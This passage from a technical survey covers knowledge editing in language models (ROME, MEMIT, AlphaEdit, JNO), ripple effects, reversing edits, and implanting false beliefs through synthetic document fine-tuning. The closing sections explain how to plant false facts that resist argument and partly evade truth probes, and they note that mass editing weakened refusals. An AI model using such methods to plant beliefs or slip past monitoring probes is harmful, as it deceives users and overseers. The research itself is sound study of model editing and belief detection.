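On average over many facts, ROME's edits generalised best in the middle layers and at the subject's last token, where tracing had found the strongest effects. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the MLPs there store the facts.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested, fact by fact, whether the layers where tracing locates a fact match the layers where editing it works. They took 652 facts that GPT-J gets right, traced each one, and edited each at nine different layers. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but the edits still worked. On a scale where 1 means the new answer's probability rose as far as it could, ROME averaged 0.99 at layer 6, its usual layer in GPT-J, and more than 0.96 at every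 other tested layer except the last.

At layer 6, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, tracing effect and edit success were almost unrelated. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

Scores this close to the maximum vary too little for tracing to predict much, and much of the variation between layers probably comes from the last layer, where editing works badly. But Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they scored paraphrases and similar subjects instead. They also tried other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one, where knowing the fact's location ought to help most. Across all the tasks and four editing methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. *Does Localization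 Inform Editing?* suggests that many layers could store a given fact and that training happens to store it in some of them. An edit to a different layer can override what those layers contribute.

If so, the middle layers must be good places to edit for another reason. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, found that a subject's key varies less with wording in earlier layers, which would make those layers better for editing whether or not the facts are there. In GPT-J, the average cosine similarity between a subject's key in the original prompt and its key in a rephrased one fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. An edit tied to a key that changes with the wording will often fail when the prompt is rephrased. Success on paraphrases accordingly dropped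 from 99.5% for edits at layer 5 to 73.0% for edits at layer 20.

The choice of layer matters, however, when the model has to use the new fact in a longer inference. An edit in the wrong layer can let the model answer a direct question correctly but leave the fact unavailable to some of the components that should use it. To say which country contains the world's tallest building, GPT-J has to identify the building early enough for later layers to look up its country. He and colleagues tested edits to both steps. When the edited fact was the first step, the model answered 28.3% of such questions correctly after an edit at layer 5 but only 3.3% after an edit at layer 20. When it was the second step, accuracy was 3.9% after the layer 5 edit and 10.0% after the layer 20 edit. Copying the edit into six layers raised average accuracy to 31.6%, from 16.1% for layer 5 alone. But on a separate test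 of similar subjects, the true answer stayed ahead in only 17.0% of cases after the six-layer edit, compared with 76.3% after the single edit.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) gives a mechanical explanation of why edits succeed in layers that don't supply the fact. Suppose early layers write information about the Eiffel Tower into the residual stream and late layers read it. Editing the matrix *W* of any MLP in between can make that MLP output almost any vector, including one that the late layers will read as Rome. The edit can therefore work through a path that the model doesn't normally use.

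One of the paper's experiments on GPT-2 XL shows such a path. The researchers ran the model on "The Colosseum is in" and "The Eiffel Tower is in", then looked for a single direction inside an MLP along which copying the value from the first run into the second would change the answer to Rome. They found such directions, but copying the MLP's entire activation had almost no effect. If this MLP had been supplying the tower's location, replacing all of its activity should have changed the answer. In a different task, where the model has to choose between two people's names, the researchers found directions like these even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

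The paper shows that, in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, ROME's edits are almost equivalent to interventions of this sort. The edits are still real, since an edit is supposed to alter the model. On this account, the illusion is to infer that the edited layer had stored the fact.

The same problem arises beyond single facts. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) examines truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, the units that make up its attention layers. Earlier work had identified the 16 heads whose activity best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a simple "truthful" vector at those heads made the model's answers more truthful, while adding one at 16 random heads usually had very little effect. This looks like good evidence that truthfulness is located in the chosen heads.

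Wang and Veitch suspected that the simple vectors were just poor edits, so they trained the best edit they could at each set of heads, using pairs of true and false answers to the same question. Each layer's edit had the same rank-one form as ROME's, with one vector that sets its strength for a given input and another that sets its direction. As a benchmark, they trained such edits at every head in the model. The optimised edits at the 16 chosen heads matched the benchmark, but those at 16 random heads were often just as good. When they edited 24 random heads one at a time, five matched the benchmark. None of the five distinguished true answers from false ones especially well.

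Alpaca's truthfulness is a general disposition, and these edits act on attention, so the result doesn't necessarily apply to facts in MLPs. But together with the findings on GPT-J, it points to a general weakness in inferring where a fact is stored from a successful edit. Success is evidence that a layer held the fact only if the edit would have been less likely to succeed had the fact been elsewhere. Suppose edits succeed 99% of the time in the right layer and 96% of the time in a wrong one. Someone who is 20% confident that a certain layer stores the fact should be only about 20.5% confident after a successful edit there. A capable optimiser weakens the evidence further by bringing the success rate in the wrong places closer to the rate in the right ones.

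### One mask for many edits

If the old fact was stored outside the edited weights, it may still be there after the edit. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) asked why changing one layer is enough if a model has several routes to a fact and can self-repair. They proposed that ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact without erasing it, and that edits to different facts do so through the same small set of weights.

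To look for that set, they trained a mask, a grid of ones and zeros with one entry for each weight in the edited matrix. Multiplying each weight by its entry sets some weights to zero and leaves the others at their edited values. For ROME, they made 3,000 separate edits covering ten kinds of fact and trained one mask on all of them. The training objective favoured masks that made the old answer more probable than the new one. It penalised zeroing more than about 10% of the weights or moving the model's predictions far from those of the unedited model. Each training example used the matrix from a different edit, so the mask could not just fit one edit's pattern.

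Holmov and colleagues then tested the mask on edits to 1,700 other facts of the same ten kinds. They repeated the experiment in three models, training a new mask for each. For MEMIT, which changes many facts at once, they trained the mask on a batch of 1,000 edits and tested it on another 1,000, masking only one of the edited layers. They counted an edit as reversed if the old answer became more probable than the new one.

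| Method | Model | Weights set to zero | Training edits reversed | Unseen edits reversed | Same top prediction as unedited model, unseen edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 83% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME | Llama-3.2 3B | 10.0% | 90% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 87% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT | Llama-3.2 3B | 8.8% | 87% | 78% | 65% |
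| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 88% | 70% | 60% |

Before masking, the ROME-edited models preferred the old answer in less than 2% of cases. The masks also worked on ten kinds of fact not used in training, reversing 77% of those ROME edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama.

The masks did this without wrecking the model. Editing GPT-2 XL with ROME raised average perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 17.8 to 44.5, and the mask lowered it to 25.7. In Llama, the edits had barely raised perplexity, and the mask raised it slightly, from 9.6 to 10.1.

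Holmov and colleagues also applied the mask while ROME was making new edits, and the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that edits need the masked weights, although more than a third succeeded without them. A random mask of the same size would be a useful comparison, because removing any tenth of the weights in a matrix might hinder editing.

### The proposed mechanism

Holmov and colleagues attribute the results to what happens after the edited layer. They measured how much each layer adds to the answer's score. In GPT-2 XL, the edited MLP's contribution was 35 times as large for an edited fact as for an original one (4.55 versus 0.13). Attention in the following layers also contributed far more than usual, while later MLPs behaved much as they do for unedited facts. On their account, the edit writes an abnormally strong signal into the stream, later attention layers focus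 on it, and the old fact never reaches the output even though the network still encodes it. With the mask on, the strong signal disappeared and attention's contribution fell back.

The evidence that an edited fact produces an abnormally strong signal is good for GPT-2 XL, where edited facts had an average probability of 87%, compared with 4.5% for unedited ones. The evidence is weaker for Llama, where edited answers averaged less than 0.02%. That was several times the figure for the original answers, but still very low. In Llama, the extra contribution from attention also appeared only in layers 19 to 21, well past where the edit was made.

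A larger contribution from attention doesn't show that attention is behaving differently either. An attention head multiplies what it reads by a weight and passes on the result. If the edited layer writes a signal 35 times stronger, the head will pass on much more of it even if it attends to the subject's name as much as before. The old answer can lose to the new one whether or not the edit changes where the model attends, so telling the two cases apart would require comparing the attention weights before and after the edit.

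### Whether the old fact survives

The best argument that the old fact survives an edit is that the mask is the same for every fact, so it cannot contain the birthplace or employer of a person whose edit was not used to train it. When the old answer returns for such a person, the information must come from weights that the edit and the mask left in place. In another test, Holmov and colleagues zeroed the 30% of weights that the edit had changed most, which also removed whatever those weights held before the edit. This reversed more than 90% of edits, so in those cases the old answers did not depend on the zeroed weights.

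The result is less clear about whether an edited model still retrieves the old fact while it runs. ROME adds an update to *W*, so anyone who knew the update could subtract it and recover the original matrix exactly. This would restore even a fact that was stored only in *W* and that the edited model had no way to retrieve. Easy reversal therefore doesn't show whether other layers still supply "Paris" and the new signal overpowers it, or the model has stopped retrieving "Paris" but its weights still contain enough information to restore it.

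Some evidence suggests that these updates are easy to spot. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, split each edited matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered by size, and discarded the largest few. They needed no information about the edit or the original weights. In GPT-2 XL, the largest piece had nearly the same direction as ROME's update, and dropping the first 11 pieces restored the model's original output in 94.5% of cases. The best rates were 80% for GPT-J and Llama 3 and about 63% for Qwen2.5. So an edit can be reversible because its update is easy to distinguish from the rest of the matrix, whether or not the edit erased the old fact.

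Removing an edit doesn't always bring the old answer back. When Youssef and colleagues dropped 14 pieces from GPT-J's edited matrix, the model gave the original answer in 80.0% of cases, the new answer in 2.3%, and some third answer in the remaining 18% or so. The third answers may be damage from the repair, since the discarded pieces also contained some of the original matrix, but they could also mean that the edited layer had helped recall the original fact.

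He et al. found more direct evidence that the old fact stays active. In 46% of the edited cases they examined, the original answer was still among the model's ten most probable next tokens, with no mask or repair. They suggest that ROME adds a stronger competing signal and leaves the old one in place. The figure needs a baseline, though, because "Paris" might be in the top ten for many questions about where a landmark is, even for landmarks that weren't in the model's training data.

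Similar caution applies to the reversal scores. The unedited model usually gives the false answers in these tests a lower probability than the old, true ones, so weakening an edit will often make the old answer more likely than the false one even if it doesn't restore the model's recall of the fact. On a stricter test, the masks restored the unedited model's top prediction for 60% to 78% of unseen edits. But unedited GPT-2 XL gave the old answers an average probability of only 4.5%, so its top prediction must often have been something else.

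A cleaner experiment would apply the same edit and a mask to two models, one of which never learned the old facts. If the old answers came back only in the model that had learned them, that would rule out guessing. Showing that the edited model still retrieves the old facts would require another test, such as blocking the other layers' contributions one at a time and checking whether the new answer's lead grows.

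Existing results make it very likely that most edited models keep enough information to recover the old fact. How much that matters depends on the purpose of the edit. When an edit updates Germany's chancellor from Olaf Scholz to Friedrich Merz, an example from Youssef and colleagues, the old association is harmless and even useful, because the model should still be able to say who held the office before. But if the edit was meant to hide someone's home address, anyone with the weights might be able to recover the address.

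## What a single edit does to other knowledge

Suppose someone uses ROME to make GPT-J treat the British actress Kate Winslet as a citizen of France. The model's answer about the capital of her country of citizenship should then change too, but its answer about her place of birth should not. The edit can fail if the model still gives London as the capital, or if it now gives Lyon as her birthplace.

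Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a collection called RippleEdits that tests for both failures. Its edits concern facts from the public database Wikidata, and its questions lie within two steps of the edited fact. For Winslet, five of its six tests might look like this:

| Test | Prompt | Right answer after the edit |
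|---|---|---|
| Composition with the new object | The capital of Kate Winslet's country of citizenship is | Paris |
| Composition through another subject | The actress who played Rose in *Titanic* is a citizen of | France |
| Alias | Kate Elizabeth Winslet is a citizen of | France |
| Preservation | Besides France, Kate Winslet is a citizen of | the UK, if the edit added a citizenship |
| Relation specificity | Kate Winslet was born in | Reading |

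The sixth test, logical generalisation, covers facts that follow from the meaning of the edited relation. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, the brother should also have Prince as a sibling. Preservation and relation specificity check for unwanted changes, and the other four tests check for missing ones.

Some of these tests are harder than others for ROME because its edits respond to the last token of the subject's name. An alias that ends in "Winslet" will usually trigger the edit, but a description of her role in *Titanic* may not.

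Relation specificity is hard because a token's activations in GPT-J depend only on the text up to that token. "Kate Winslet is a citizen of" and "Kate Winslet was born in" therefore produce the same key at "Winslet", and the edited layer adds the same vector to the residual stream for both. Only later layers can separate her citizenship from her birthplace. ROME's optimiser penalises changes to the completion of "Kate Winslet is a", but not changes to the model's predictions about her birthplace.

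Composition requires later layers to use "France" as the input to another lookup. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) suggest why this may fail in a case study in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*. They edited layer 17 of GPT-2 XL so that Elon Musk was born in Germany, then read off the model's top prediction at each layer. "Germany" was the top prediction from layer 24, whereas in the unedited model nothing indicating South Africa reached the top ten until layer 39. The edit may have supplied the answer word more than a fact about Musk that other parts of the network could use, though this is a single example.

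### Scores on RippleEdits

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had successfully changed the target fact, and asked only questions whose original answers the model had known. A low score therefore can't be due to a failed edit or to missing background knowledge. In 2023, the editing methods' average scores across the tests ranged from 38% to 66%, depending on the method, the model and the set of facts.

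The models did better when the researchers put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", instead of editing the weights. For LLaMA, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, this scored 29 percentage points higher than ROME on average. Since LLaMA could draw many of the inferences when the new fact was in the prompt, much of the failure comes from how the edit stores the fact.

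An edit can also change dependent facts without making them correct. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 questions that LLaMA got wrong after ROME edits. LLaMA gave the old answer to only 20.5% of them. For 45% it produced something like "unknown", and for the rest it named a wrong object or wrote unrelated text. The sample probably understates how often edits have no effect, because it includes preservation tests, where the old answer counts as correct. Still, many dependent facts had changed incorrectly.

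The same problem occurs in more recent models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) followed the original protocol with 100 separate MEMIT edits to facts about popular subjects. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99 of the edits worked. Accuracy was 100% on aliases, 39% on composition with the new object and 6% on logical generalisation. It was 41% on relation specificity, so most of the facts that should have stayed the same changed. In Llama 3 8B, 44 edits worked, and the four scores, in the same order, were 100%, 45%, 19% and 65%. These samples are small, but the gap between aliases and logical generalisation is too large to be due to chance.

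### Predicting which facts an edit will disturb

Some unwanted changes affect facts about different subjects. In *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) tried to predict these changes before making an edit. Their method, CLaRE, runs the model on a prompt for each fact and records the residual stream vector at the last token of the subject's name. The vector comes from the last of the middle layers that editing methods usually change, which is layer 9 in GPT-J. The entanglement score of two facts is the cosine similarity between their vectors.

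Baser and colleagues collected 11,427 facts about 6,140 subjects. In GPT-J, the most entangled fact was Kate Winslet's citizenship, which had an entanglement score above 0.7 with 1,257 others, or 11% of the collection. Links often join facts about different subjects, as 87.9% of them did in one GPT-J cluster of 1,149 facts. Someone who edited Winslet's citizenship and checked only her other attributes could miss much of the disturbance to other facts.

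To test CLaRE's entanglement scores, the researchers took 1,000 pairs of facts in each of three models, edited one fact in each pair and measured how much the model's output changed for the other. Across five editing methods, the rank correlation between the scores and these changes ranged from 0.70 to 0.92. For GradSim, an earlier predictor from *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024), it ranged from 0.31 to 0.69. GradSim compares gradients, which are the directions in which training on each fact would move the weights. CLaRE's correlations were on average 62.2% higher than GradSim's in relative terms. With AlphaEdit in GPT-J, for example, the correlation was 0.547 for GradSim and 0.805 for CLaRE, an increase of 47.2%.

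The ROME update gives a reason to expect this result, because it shifts the layer's output most for inputs whose keys resemble the edited one. But the correlations probably overstate how well CLaRE would do on randomly chosen facts. Baser and colleagues picked pairs that covered a wide range of disturbance, which tends to raise a correlation. For Llama 3, their separate comparison of layers also gives lower correlations (0.62 to 0.71) than the main results for the same measure of disturbance (0.80 to 0.88). GradSim was also at some disadvantage, because it was designed to predict whether wanted changes would propagate.

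CLaRE predicts how much an edit will change another answer, but not whether that change is right. An editor who changes Winslet's citizenship wants the model's answer about her nationality to change too, but not its answer about where Audrey Hepburn is buried, even if both are entangled with the edited fact. To tell these cases apart, somebody still has to know which facts depend on which.

### Teaching a model to say "glam"

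Rozner and Shain (2026), in *Perturbation*, find representations by tracking how a change to a model spreads. In their main illustration, they train a language model on one altered sentence so that it prefers "glam" to "duck" in "A ___ quacks". They then check whether "glam" has also become more likely relative to "duck" in other sentences, where "duck" may mean an animal, a food or a movement. If the shift appears mainly where "duck" means the animal, the network distinguishes that sense from the others.

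The training usually takes between one and five steps and may adjust every weight. It lowers the quantity

log *p*(duck | context) − log *p*(glam | context)

The researchers ran the test on 20 nouns with several senses, using 100 sentences for each. In ModernBERT-large, a model that fills in missing words, the change spread more within a sense than between senses. The separation score was 0.87, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. An untrained copy of the network scored 0.55.

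They found a similar division between two uses of the suffix "-er", as in "teacher" and "taller". Training RoBERTa-large to drop the suffix in one sentence multiplied the odds of dropping it in sentences with the same use by about 5.6 on average, and had almost no effect on sentences with the other use. In the untrained network, the change instead spread to sentences that shared tokens with the training sentence.

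A third experiment, on sentence structure, altered sentences such as "I know who the man liked", in which "who" stands for the missing object of "liked". In the language model Pythia 1.4B, the change spread much more to other constructions with such a gap than to nearly identical sentences without one. Average perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 23.58 to 23.60.

These changes were fairly selective even though they could alter the whole network, whereas ROME alters a single matrix and can still disturb the model's answer about a person's birthplace. But Rozner and Shain studied only which words a model is more likely to produce. They did not test whether a model that produces "glam" also answers that glams lay eggs, which is the kind of consequence RippleEdits measures.

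### When an edit distorts a whole structure

Facts about months or family trees are connected, so moving one item may disturb the arrangement of the rest. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, studied this in a small, fully controlled setting. They arranged 2,048 numbered entities in three circular orders, each shuffled at random. Within each order, eight relations linked an entity to its neighbours up to four places away in either direction. They trained a two-layer transformer on random walks through these links.

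The network recalled between 94% and 99% of the facts in each order. It also inferred relations that the researchers had withheld from training, such as an anticlockwise neighbour that follows from a clockwise one. When Nishi and colleagues plotted its internal vectors, the entities lay on a ring.

The researchers then used ROME to change which entity was next to a given one, and measured accuracy on facts in an order that the edit should have preserved. Accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points when the new neighbour was one place away from the old one, by 67 points at two places, and by about 75 at three or four. The plotted rings broke up as accuracy fell, an effect they call representation shattering.

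An edit of this kind contradicts the other relations in its own order, which still imply the entity's old position, so no consistent ring could satisfy both the edit and those relations. That can't fully explain the damage, because the edits also damaged facts in the two other orders. Accuracy also fell by about 22 points on average after edits that corrected facts the network had learned wrongly, even though those edits removed an inconsistency.

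To measure the distortion, Nishi and colleagues compared the distances between all pairs of entities before and after the edit:

*R* = ‖*D*(after) − *D*(before)‖ / ‖*D*(before)‖

After corrective edits, this number predicted the loss of accuracy well (*r*² = 0.905). But it also rises if two entities trade places on an otherwise perfect ring. A clean exchange of roles would therefore look like distortion, and only tests of the network's answers could distinguish the two.

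The researchers found a milder version of the effect in Llama 3 8B. They used MEMIT to make 36 edits to statements such as "January is followed eight months later by the month of September", moving each answer one, two or three months earlier. The ring of months became more distorted as the shift grew, and the model's score on a general reasoning test gradually declined. These effects took dozens of edits aimed at one small structure, so one ordinary edit to a large model probably wouldn't cause the huge losses seen in the two-layer network.

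### How one edit can wreck a model

A single edit can nevertheless make a large model collapse, mostly because of a numerical fault. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) reports that some individual ROME edits raised perplexity above 1,000 in each of three language models. Benz and colleagues reproduced the effect in GPT-2 XL by changing the answer to "China is located on the continent of" to Antarctica, which raised perplexity fiftyfold. The subject of that prompt, "China", is a single token at the start. Two similar edits did no such harm. The subject of one was "Germany", a single token in the middle of the prompt, and the subject of the other was "Sri Lanka", which began the prompt but had more than one token.

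*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) traces the problem to two causes acting together. ROME's official code used two different keys for the same subject, one taken from the prompt alone and the other averaged over prompts with random text in front. These keys are normally similar. But the first token of a text has very unusual activations in these models, and "China" is the first token only in the prompt without random text, so its two keys are very different.

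The ROME formula divides by (*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ*k*∗, which contains the key *k*∗ twice. If the same key is used both times, this is a weighted sum of squares and stays well above zero, but if an averaged key is mixed with the key from the prompt alone, it can come close to zero. In the two-neuron example used to explain ROME, *C*⁻¹*k*∗ was (0.25, 1) and the denominator was 1.25. Suppose we add a third neuron that is inactive in the averaged key, so that *C*⁻¹*k*∗ becomes (0.25, 1, 0). If the key from the prompt alone is (0.04, 0, 5), the mixed denominator is only 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01. With the same gap to close, the update becomes 125 times as large, and it greatly changes the output for any input that even slightly resembles the averaged key. In the China edit, both the denominator and the size of the update were off by three orders of magnitude.

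Using one kind of key throughout prevents the collapse. Most of the damage came from a faulty division, so the collapse provides little evidence about whether concepts in a network are entangled.

Ordinary edits do gradual damage as they accumulate. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) distinguishes this from the sudden damage of a single "disabling edit", which ruins a sequence of edits wherever in the sequence it occurs. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a way to limit the damage, reports results for the editing method MEMIT. After 2,000 successive edits to Llama 3 8B, made in batches, the new answers were more probable than the old ones in only 65.7% of cases. For similar subjects, the true answers were still more probable than the new ones in 51.6% of cases, down from 89.5% before editing. MEMIT did much better on GPT-J, where 98.6% of the new answers were more probable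 than the old ones after the same number of edits.

### Keeping an update away from preserved facts

Where MEMIT balances new facts against old ones, AlphaEdit tries to rule out any effect on the old ones. It samples 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and collects their keys as the columns of a matrix *K*₀. It then finds the directions in which these keys have almost no extent and builds a matrix *P* that keeps only the part of a key along those directions. For an update Δ, this gives

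(*W* + Δ*P*)*K*₀ = *WK*₀

because *PK*₀ is zero. The layer returns the same outputs as before for every sampled key.

Suppose a layer has three neurons and the preserved keys use only the first two. *P* then sets the first two numbers of any key to zero and keeps the third. A new fact with the key (1, 1, 1) can still change the output through the third neuron, and a preserved fact with the key (2, 1, 0) is unaffected. But if the new key were (1, 1, 0), *P* would reduce it to zero and the edit would be impossible. Real keys rarely leave a direction completely unused, so AlphaEdit treats directions with very small measured activity as if they had none, which makes the protection approximate.

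After 2,000 successive edits to Llama 3 with AlphaEdit, the new answers were ahead in 98.9% of cases. The true answers for similar subjects stayed ahead in 67.9%, well above MEMIT's figure but more than 20 points below the unedited model's. Suresh and Hariharan (2026) obtained nearly the same results in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, then continued to 10,000 edits. Performance held up to 3,000 edits and deteriorated after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits also lowered scores on general language tests and weakened the models' refusals of unsafe requests. One likely reason is that there are a limited number of unused directions, so later edits increasingly compete with earlier ones.

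When a prompt begins with Winslet's name, her citizenship and birthplace share a key, so no projection of keys can change the layer's output for one and keep it fixed for the other. AlphaEdit can protect other subjects from the edit, but her birthplace still depends on how later layers process the new vector. Its objective also has no term for facts that should change.

### Editing the neighbours together

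*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how five editing methods affected related facts in GPT-J. On average, 62.5% of the facts that depended on the edited fact changed as they should, but 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same became wrong. AlphaEdit correctly changed more of the dependent facts than ROME (66.8% against 60.5%), but it also disturbed more of the facts that should have stayed the same (71.2% against 65.9%).

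Overlap between keys was involved in both the wanted changes and the damage. Dependent facts followed an edit most often when their keys were moderately close to the edited one. When the keys were very close, propagation could get worse if the facts needed different answers. Damage was greater when the edited key was closer to those of facts that should stay the same. Simply reducing overlap might therefore prevent some of the wanted changes too.

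Their remedy, Joint Neighborhood Optimization (JNO), starts by listing the facts that should change along with the edit and nearby facts that should not. It then chooses the new value vectors *v* for all the changing facts together, by minimising

Σ −log *p*(new answer | *vᵢ*) + α Σ (1 + *dᵢ*)‖*vᵢ* − *Wkᵢ*‖² + β Σ *sᵢⱼ*‖*vᵢ* − *vⱼ*‖²

The first term makes each new answer likely. The second keeps changes small, with a larger penalty *dᵢ* for a fact whose key is close to that of a preserved fact. The third keeps two value vectors similar when their keys are similar, as measured by *sᵢⱼ*, because a matrix needs large entries to return very different outputs for nearly identical inputs. A gate then rejects an edit if the planned vectors fail to produce the right answers. JNO applies the accepted changes with AlphaEdit's projection.

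Huang and colleagues requested 839 edits to Llama 3 8B, one after another, and used the same lists of neighbouring facts for every method. The scores are percentages and include the requests that the gate rejected.

| Method | Edited fact | Logical generalisation | Aliases | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96.3 | 53.8 | 58.2 | 36.1 |
| MEMIT | 95.2 | 58.3 | 61.1 | 43.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.2 | 60.5 | 62.6 | 55.7 |
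| JNO without the gate | 98.9 | 66.4 | 67.7 | 66.5 |
| JNO | 96.2 | 72.1 | 73.3 | 72.4 |

JNO improves both propagation and preservation, through different parts of its objective. Removing the middle term lowered relation specificity by 16.3 points but logical generalisation by only 1.3. Removing the last term reduced logical generalisation by 10.9 points and relation specificity by 4.1. The gate rejected 3.7% of requests, yet it raised the other scores by about six points, probably because a bad edit early in a sequence harms the facts tested later.

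Logical generalisation is much higher here than in Park and Jo's test, even for the older methods. This is probably mainly because every method received the neighbouring facts as further edits, though the scoring also differs. JNO coordinates these edits well, but rules and a language model have to list them first, because the network does not derive them from the original edit. An audit found about 90% of the lists valid and free of conflicts. If the list for Winslet leaves out the capital of her new country, JNO has no target for that answer, and the answer will change only if the model links the new country to its capital without a separate edit.

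## Teaching a false fact by training instead of editing

Joint Neighborhood Optimization needs a list of the facts that should change along with an edit. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) supplies those related facts by training the model on thousands of written documents that take the new fact for granted. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared SDF with direct editing and with putting the false fact in the prompt, and measured how far each method produces something that works like a belief.

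One of their false facts is that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers start with several paragraphs describing a world where this is true, why it is true and some of its consequences. A language model then lists kinds of document (news articles, textbooks, academic papers) and plans, writes and revises documents of each kind. Documents like these about the brother in Dennett's thought experiment would include his name, job and address.

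For each fact, the main experiments used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on this mix with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a low-rank correction (here, rank 64) to add to them. ROME and MEMIT require somebody to choose the layers that will hold the new fact, but this training could spread the change across all the weights LoRA corrected.

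The 24 facts fell into four groups, according to how strongly they conflict with what the model had already learned.

| Kind of fact | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Event before the end of the model's training data | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
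| Event after the end of the training data | 5 | Syria's government crushed the uprising of December 2024 |

For the prompting method, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts per fact and the researchers kept the most effective one. For direct editing, they split the description of the false world into single-sentence claims and used AlphaEdit to apply each claim as an edit, so the edits included many of the neighbouring facts too.

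### Three tests of belief depth

A model that treats 450°F as the normal temperature should use it even when the question is about something else. Slocum and colleagues asked the model for smart oven code, safety rules for a bakery kitchen, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast its ovens wear out. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one. Prompting and SDF both led the model to use most of the false facts in such tasks, except mainly the egregious ones. AlphaEdit mostly failed, often implanting only one clause of the story.

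The comparison slightly disadvantages AlphaEdit, because the method links a short subject to a short object, and a claim such as "the 2022 Kansas abortion amendment passed by 52% to 48%" doesn't split easily into those two parts. But rewording each claim in many more ways brought no consistent improvement.

The effects of SDF also carried over to other languages. The documents were all in English, yet the model endorsed the false facts just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. The cheese edit to GPT-2 did not carry over to "fromage", but GPT-2 is a far weaker model and may never have connected the two words well.

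Slocum and colleagues then tried to argue the model out of its false facts. They told it that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns. Models given the fact only in a prompt often gave it up, but SDF models mostly kept it, and some tried to persuade the opposing model. In Qwen3-32B, which can reason at length before answering, up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning hardly changed how often the model endorsed the false facts, and it switched positions partway through in at most 10% of cases. They suggest this may be partly because developers don't train models to question what they have learned.

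A model trained with SDF could also be pretending that the false fact is true. To test this, the researchers told an unmodified model to pretend the same thing. It did well on direct questions but much worse when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning, so SDF does more than produce ordinary pretending. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that a model may still be playing a role, or may hold an implanted fact only in some contexts.

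The remaining test looks at the model's activations. A linear probe takes an activation vector *a* and computes

σ(*w*ᵀ*a*)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training the probe means finding a direction *w* that gives true statements scores near 1 and false ones scores near 0. Slocum and colleagues trained probes on 200 statements about unrelated subjects and then applied them to the implanted facts. After SDF, the probes usually classed the false claim as true and the true claim it had replaced as false. But they did so after prompting as well, and prompted models abandon the claim under pressure. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a post on LessWrong, argues that when a mere system prompt passes a test of belief, the fault lies with the test.

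Slocum and colleagues therefore built a harder test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 subjects for which they had implanted nothing. They trained a probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of the 60 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each subject. The probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all those about events after the end of the training data and three of the five about events before it.

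Most implanted facts still looked different from ordinary knowledge, but this doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieved them. The synthetic documents use words for surprise much more often than ordinary web text does. When the researchers broke the probe's direction down into features learned by a sparse autoencoder, some responded to hypothetical scenarios and others to how normal or unusual something is. The probe may therefore have picked up the documents' tone as well as their falsity.

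### Missing neighbours or too little training

Training was consistently least effective for egregiously false facts. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to critique a text that stated it.

One explanation is that a belief depends on related beliefs. The law of gravity is connected to the length of the year, the tides and the orbits of satellites, and training on 40,000 documents may leave most of those connections unchanged. Another is that the model had been trained on far more text that agreed with the true law than with the false one, so more documents supporting the false law would have worked.

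The number of training documents clearly matters. For the more plausible facts, 10,000 documents were enough for high scores on simple questions, while scores for egregious facts kept improving with more. The probability that the unmodified model gave to the false answer also predicted success fairly well, with an *r*² near 0.6 on most measures. This correlation fits both explanations, because a claim contradicted by many related facts will also start out improbable.

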